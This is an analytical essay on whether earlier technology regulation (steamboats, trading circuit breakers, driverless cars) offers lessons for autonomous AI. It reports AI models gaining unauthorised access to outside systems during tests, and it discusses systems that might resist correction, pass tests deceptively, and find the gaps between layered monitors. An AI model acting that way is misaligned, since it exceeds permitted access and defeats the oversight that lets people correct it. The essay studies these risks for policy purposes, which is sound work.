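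All these lessons depend on the choice of cases. Vermeer picked his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* is about a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Critics said the bill was too weak to prevent harm and would slow the industry. The article presents American steamboat and food laws that were too weak and a British road law that was too strict. Williamson's list leaves out new medicines, which most rich countries require companies to show are safe before selling them. Bartrip complained in 1980 that historians preferred successful reforms to failed ones. Boilers on land in Britain help correct this, because bills for compulsory inspection kept failing from 1869 through the 1880s.

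Individual histories can still show that a kind of rule is possible and how it worked. Under the 1852 Act, a government with little technical expertise made steamboats safer within a year or two. But these histories can't show how often such rules succeed. To learn that, someone would have to list dangerous technologies before knowing how their regulation turned out and, for each one, compare its accidents with how much it was used, as Langlois and colleagues did for steamboats.

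## Whether autonomous AI makes earlier regulatory lessons inapplicable

The rules that made boilers and wiring safer were based on the assumptions that a person was responsible for each machine, that society could recover when one failed, and that lawmakers had time to act before the next failure. Supporters of the break view give four arguments that autonomous AI undermines such assumptions. Trading programs, driverless cars and AI agents already act without step-by-step approval, so their record provides some evidence on each argument.

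### When nobody is holding the tool

One argument is about responsibility:

1. Rules for tools work by binding the person who uses the tool.
2. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so the person who started it may neither intend nor foresee what it does.
3. Therefore, rules for tools miss much of what AI agents do.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that lawmakers have fallen into an "analogy trap", treating AI as a product, a platform, infrastructure or a general-purpose technology and borrowing a set of rules each time. It blames the general-purpose technology analogy for the way the EU's AI Act sorts systems by use instead of capability. As a result, regulators look closely only after developers have made the most important design choices. The article proposes treating some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and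 enterprises. The proposal is based on what the systems do and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious or should count as a legal person.

Some systems cited as examples of autonomous AI, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on loans, don't need a new regulatory category. A bank chooses its lending system, sets the system's limits and keeps the profit, so a regulator who objects to the results can give orders to the bank.

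The comparison with enterprises also supports the view that earlier regulatory lessons still apply, because courts have long dealt with actors that are not human tools. A company can break the law even if nobody in it planned the result. An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if it did not foresee what they did. Courts can treat software the same way. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812.

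An employee can also lose a job or go to prison, and a company can lose its money. An AI agent has nothing to lose, so any deterrent has to work on the firm that deployed it or the developer that trained it. That fails if the firm has no money, as was the case with many steamboat owners, or if nobody can tell which firm was at fault. If a shopper's agent buys the wrong medicine from a pharmacy's agent, and both run on models from other companies, it may be hard to tell who was at fault. The law firm Ashurst calls this the "many hands" problem in its summary of a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators. The forum holds that autonomy doesn't reduce anyone's legal accountability. But according to another law firm, Wiggin, it also warned that errors passing from agent to agent could make responsibility harder to establish.

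Congress faced a similar difficulty in 1838, when it made an explosion count as evidence of the steamboat owner's negligence. The EU has done something comparable for software. Its revised product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but the case is too technical for the injured person to prove. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as an agent's bad purchase. The European Commission also proposed a liability law specifically for AI but dropped it in 2025.

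### Driverless cars

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. The old rule had stopped working, as the argument about responsibility predicts, but the state had already passed a law to fix the problem. Since July 2026 police have been able to send the company a notice of the violation.

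California also controls how much autonomy a car gets. A company needs one permit to test cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one and a third to offer them to the public, and a separate agency decides whether it may charge for rides. The state can suspend these permits. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxis a year later.

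Regulators depend on companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required them to do so. Companies at first had one day to report serious crashes, and since 2025 they have had five. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report. Permits and reporting rules can work without a driver to blame, but only if the company fears losing its permit.

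Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record so far. The company reported that over 127 million miles, up to September 2025, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo did the comparison itself, but the raw crash reports are public and the gap is large.

Deaths are harder to assess. If a fleet has no fatal crashes, the number of miles it must drive to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below r per mile is

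n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. Human drivers would have caused only one or two deaths in Waymo's 127 million miles, so its record is still too short to show much about deaths. The calculation also assumes that the driver stays the same, but Waymo regularly updates its software. Each update could introduce new faults, so strictly speaking some of the earlier miles no longer count.

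Software updates also make faults easier to correct. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 taxis after some had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The recall was a software update, which can reach every car within days. But the Austin school district reported more violations after Waymo's first fix, so a quick update does not guarantee that the fault is gone.

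### When accidents outrun the rules

The next argument is about speed:

1. Regulators have mostly learned what to require from accidents.
2. This takes years, and the lesson helps only if the technology hasn't changed much in the meantime.
3. AI agents can do serious damage in minutes, and developers replace the models several times a year.
4. Therefore, rules based on past accidents will arrive after the damage and apply to systems that are no longer in use.

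Automated trading has tested how regulators handle machines that act too fast for people. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. According to the official report on this "flash crash", a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

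An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Individual shares had no such safeguard. Some sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Within five weeks, regulators approved a five-minute trading pause for individual shares. They moved this fast partly because American markets had used circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, since the crash of 1987. In November 2010 they adopted a rule requiring any broker that gives a customer's program direct access to an exchange to run its own checks, which block orders that are clearly mistaken or exceed a set limit. The customer can't control these checks, and the broker's chief executive must certify them every year.

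The duty didn't prevent every accident. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital updated its software but missed one of eight servers. Old code on that server sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost about $460 million, more than it could survive on its own. Regulators fined it $12 million for lacking proper checks. Knight bore most of the loss itself, which gave other firms a strong reason to avoid similar mistakes.

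A limit on an outcome, such as how far a price may move, can control a program that nobody fully understands. Steamboat inspectors needed to know why boilers burst, but regulators didn't need to settle what had caused the flash crash for the pauses to work. Five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that day, and researchers still disagree about how much he contributed.

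Circuit breakers also have drawbacks. On 24 August 2015, they paused trading nearly 1,300 times across hundreds of shares and funds, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held because traders couldn't correct the price.

AI agents are harder to pause than trading programs, which all have to go through a few exchanges. An agent with internet access may act on thousands of websites that have no shared way to stop it. The release of a stolen medical record also can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade. Circuit breakers for agents would have to be run by companies such as the model provider or the bank that handles the payments.

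The history of trading is less helpful on the speed of improvement. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then by the time a law that takes 18 months has passed, agents could handle tasks 32 times as long as when lawmakers began (2^(18/3.6) = 32). This affects rules about a system's design most. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing, so the Commission will have to keep adjusting the threshold. Rules about outcomes should last longer, and MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that firms have asked the DRCF for such rules, tied to levels of autonomy.

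### Incidents that nobody saw

An AI agent's mistake may be harder to notice than a boiler explosion. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Few people outside the field would have expected such a disclosure three weeks earlier, and it dominated arguments about AI safety into September.

Anthropic then searched its own records and, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them online. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. Anthropic found the fourth, which had happened in January,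 only in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Regulators can't learn from accidents that take seven months to find or that companies don't have to report. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's AI law. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report serious incidents, but it generally counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. By contrast, American companies must report many driverless car crashes in which nobody is hurt. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, asked OpenAI to release far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it".

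This is a weakness in how governments now learn about AI, but legislators could fix it by lowering the reporting threshold. Hashim writes in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* that the Frontier Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, would sort AI companies into tiers.

### Who decides how much autonomy to grant

A firm decides what its AI agents are allowed to do. It can let an agent only draft payments, make payments up to £50 or spend everything in the account, and a regulator can hold the firm liable for that decision. This answers much of the argument that firms can't be held responsible for agents' mistakes because they can't foresee them. Even if a firm could not foresee a particular mistake, it could foresee that an agent with full access to its accounts might make one.

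Official advice published in 2026 takes this approach. Six cybersecurity agencies advise organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks and not to give them broad access to sensitive data (Digital Watch, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*). An international financial watchdog wants firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval (The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026). These triggers resemble circuit breakers because the agent runs freely until it reaches a limit.

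Britain's regulators have mostly applied existing law. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how current rules cover personal agents. The Financial Conduct Authority followed in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Its main worry is agents that start moving money, arranging loans or investing at speed, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Some of these products need authorisation from the start. Others could come to need it as they gain abilities that a licence issued once wouldn't cover. Britain's data protection regulator has asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their agent tests, and one of its directors said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely's *AI agents* (2026) notes that these were enquiries and that nobody had been found in breach. The regulator has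 also asked for evidence towards a statutory code on agents. Spain's data protection authority published a 71-page technical guide on agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*.

Most of this is guidance, so it shows that regulators think existing law applies, not that applying it will work. The strongest legal duty is in the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system by understanding its limits, ignoring or overriding its output, and stopping it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

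McClune (2026) writes in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* that most global companies will have to comply with the Act's human oversight rule by December 2027. McClune complains that nobody has explained who should provide this oversight or how to enforce the rule. As an example of how oversight can decay, McClune cites contractors OpenAI employed to grade its models' answers, several of whom lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading.

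Oversight is also limited by how fast people can review decisions. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each decision can check 120 an hour. An agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour would need about 17 such reviewers, and they would probably stop reading carefully well before the end of the day. Approving every step can therefore work only for slow agents or rare actions. Requiring approval only for certain actions scales better, but then safety depends on whether the firm chose the right ones.

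### Systems that might resist correction

The third argument is the one that would do most damage to the historical lessons:

1. A system that pursues some goal of its own has a reason to avoid correction, because correction could stop it from reaching the goal.
2. If it is capable enough, it may behave well in tests and resist only when resistance would succeed.
3. Learning from accidents works only if people can still correct the system after the first serious one.
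4. Therefore, the first serious failure of such a system could be irreversible, and trial and error is the wrong method.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can keep control without first making sure that an AI system has good goals. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that controlling AI will become a growing share of everyone's job. Their safeguards are mostly outside the model. They include audits before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring that alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the essay, adds circuit breakers and fail-safes, which make a system stop safely when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on least privilege, the security principle of giving each program only the access its task requires.

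"AI as Normal Technology" argues that phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords, is better stopped by email filters and by browsers that block fake websites than by restricting AI models. A model that refused to write persuasive emails would frustrate honest users, and criminals could disguise their requests. For catastrophic risks, the paper recommends resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

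The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is about as capable as people, mainly as a way to buy time. It borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided the threats to anyone's computer into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password stops everyone else, but nothing stops Mossad. Intelligence agencies therefore don't rely only on locked doors, but also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. For AI, that would mean checking a model's goals.

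The disagreement is mainly about how well several safeguards work together against an intelligent opponent. If two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only one in 10,000. Engineers use this kind of redundancy to make aircraft safe. But if a system can work out which actions both safeguards miss, it can choose those, and the one-in-10,000 figure no longer applies. Layered safeguards therefore protect well against accidents and careless agents but much less well against a system that studies them.

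*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often detects and repairs them afterwards. Irreversible failures are a far bigger problem for oversight than for control, because they can't be repaired. Controls such as pre-set limits on a system's money, access and computing would still work if the system couldn't get around them.

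A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, raises the problem that people could lose control even if no AI system is hostile. In an interview, Narayanan described a future in which chief executives could pass most big decisions to AI. People would still formally be in charge, but an executive who can't judge the AI's advice has little real control over the company.

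### Is the risk too speculative to plan for?

In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system causes disaster by pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until astronomers measured its path better. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement would show that it can't happen.

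The AI Futures Project objects that forecasts of nuclear war are also personal judgments, and argues that deep uncertainty is no reason to act as if a danger were absent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and a quarter put it above 40%. The group also cites the first days of March 2020, when some experts treated a global pandemic as unproven because the virus had spread quickly only in a few places.

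This objection is right about planning, though Covid is a favourable example, since pandemics had happened many times before and no AI system has yet seized control of anything. The asteroid comparison supports spending on research, which both sides want, but it doesn't show that governments should wait for the results before preparing. Astronomers could measure the asteroid's path in weeks, but Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control.

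### Are AI systems going rogue?

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, deny that the 2026 incidents show that what the argument from resistance predicts has already happened. They think the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because it combines very general intelligence with an inability to notice that a literal reading of an instruction is absurd. They say a general intelligence would stop and question the instruction. They describe current models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions began and can't take responsibility for it. On this view, the incidents show the limits of the models' generality. Sinha similarly objects to phrases such as "rogue agency" in reports of the Hugging Face incident.

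They are probably right about many of the incidents. The Claude models, for instance, had been told that they were in a simulation. But a system can understand an instruction without caring about its purpose, just as a fraudster understands what the victim wants. It could see that people would object to its plan and carry on anyway, so the idea of a capable rogue AI is not contradictory.

Even if Archer and Suhendra are right about motives, an agent that mindlessly extends a plot into another company's servers does the same damage as one with a grudge. Boilers killed thousands of people, and they had no motives at all. The distinction still matters for choosing safeguards, because a thoughtless agent won't search for the gaps between them. If current agents are thoughtless, Narayanan and Kapoor's approach should work for now. But in the incidents, the barrier around the agents had failed,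 in Anthropic's case because of an ordinary configuration mistake, and control depends on people setting up such barriers correctly every time.

### Why the risk is low now

If the risk from today's models is low because good safeguards hold them back, it can stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models aren't yet capable enough to do great harm, it will rise with their capabilities. The best public evidence on which is true comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

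Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on both reasons. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It says safeguards should prevent catastrophe if a model's misalignment is known or appears only in certain situations, but are only "somewhat likely" to work if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

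Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

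A year earlier, METR (2025) had agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, also in part because the model's capabilities were limited. At the pace METR currently estimates, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Time horizons don't measure the ability to deceive or to evade monitoring, so this doesn't show that the danger grew tenfold. But a safety case that relies on limited capabilities needs to be checked again for every new model.

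Anthropic's own warnings may also come late. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR can publish this disagreement but can't act on it. The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR shares an office building with staff from AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. By contrast, a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, and accountants must avoid close personal ties with the firms they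 audit. Gyges is too dismissive of METR, whose criticism was public and specific, but is right that it lacks authority. Steamboat inspection became much more effective after 1852, when Congress gave inspectors exact standards and owners stopped paying them.

METR has tried to widen its reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily.

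As far as anyone can tell, the argument from resistance doesn't describe current systems, mainly because they are still too limited. Its supporters expect that limitation to disappear. For this risk, regulators would need to see safeguards hold against models capable of defeating weak safeguards, and nobody has shown that yet.

### Remedies that assume people need workers

The last argument is about inequality:

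1. Earlier remedies, such as mass schooling, trade unions, minimum wages and insurance funded from payrolls, helped people through their jobs.
2. They worked because employers needed workers, who could therefore strike, bargain and pay taxes.
3. If AI can do nearly all work cheaply, employers won't need many workers.
4. Therefore, these remedies will fail.

The conclusion follows if AI does nearly everything. If it does less, growth models suggest that the remaining human work becomes more valuable. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, unemployment is 11.9% and the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI. If unemployment would otherwise be about 4%, total pay would be about 1% higher than without AI (1.097 × 0.881/0.96). Payroll taxes would bring in roughly the same amount, but many more people would need help.

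Schooling would be the first remedy to become less effective. In the same scenario, pay falls in cognitive jobs and rises sharply in others, so sending more young people to university could leave them worse off. Training for skilled manual work would help until robots could do that work too.

The argument also leaves out remedies that never depended on jobs. Britain paid its first state pensions, in 1909, out of general taxation. Since 1982 Alaska has paid every eligible resident a yearly share of the earnings from a fund built on oil money. A government could fund similar payments with taxes on AI profits or shares in AI companies, but it would have to set them up while workers still had the votes and bargaining power to demand them. The argument depends more on how many jobs AI agents can fill than on whether they act alone.

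### Which lessons carry over

Two lessons from earlier technologies still need checking against AI. Insurers wrote the first electrical wiring rules because they paid for fires, but in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. If insurers don't cover AI, someone else has to enforce shared standards. Controlling physical ingredients, which worked for nuclear weapons, can also be applied to the advanced chips that developers need for training, but it does little once a developer has published a model that anyone can copy.

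In this table, limited autonomy means a system acts alone within set limits and a person can stop it, as with trading programs and robotaxis. Extended autonomy means a system works for hours or days across many other systems while people see mostly the results, as some AI agents now do. Uncorrectable systems could evade or resist correction, but nobody has shown that any exist.

| Earlier lesson | Limited autonomy | Extended autonomy | Uncorrectable systems |
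|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses, through a responsible operator | Carries over | Needs change: limits on access and approval triggers | Fails |
| Make whoever profits pay for the harm | Carries over | Needs change: courts presume fault when proof is too hard | Fails if the harm is irreversible |
| Learn from accidents | Carries over, with fast reporting | Needs change: companies must search for incidents and report those that hurt nobody | Fails |
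| Inspect and license | Carries over, with checks after updates | Needs change: continuous monitoring by reviewers the company can't dismiss | Fails if systems can recognise and pass tests |
| Set shared standards | Carries over | Needs change: few agreed tests and few willing insurers | Fails without a way to check a system's goals |
| Control scarce physical ingredients | Carries over for chips | Carries over for training, but fails for published models | Needs change: governments must act before training |
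| Reduce inequality by raising the value of work | Carries over | Needs change: income from sources other than jobs | Fails if AI does nearly all work, whether or not people can correct it |
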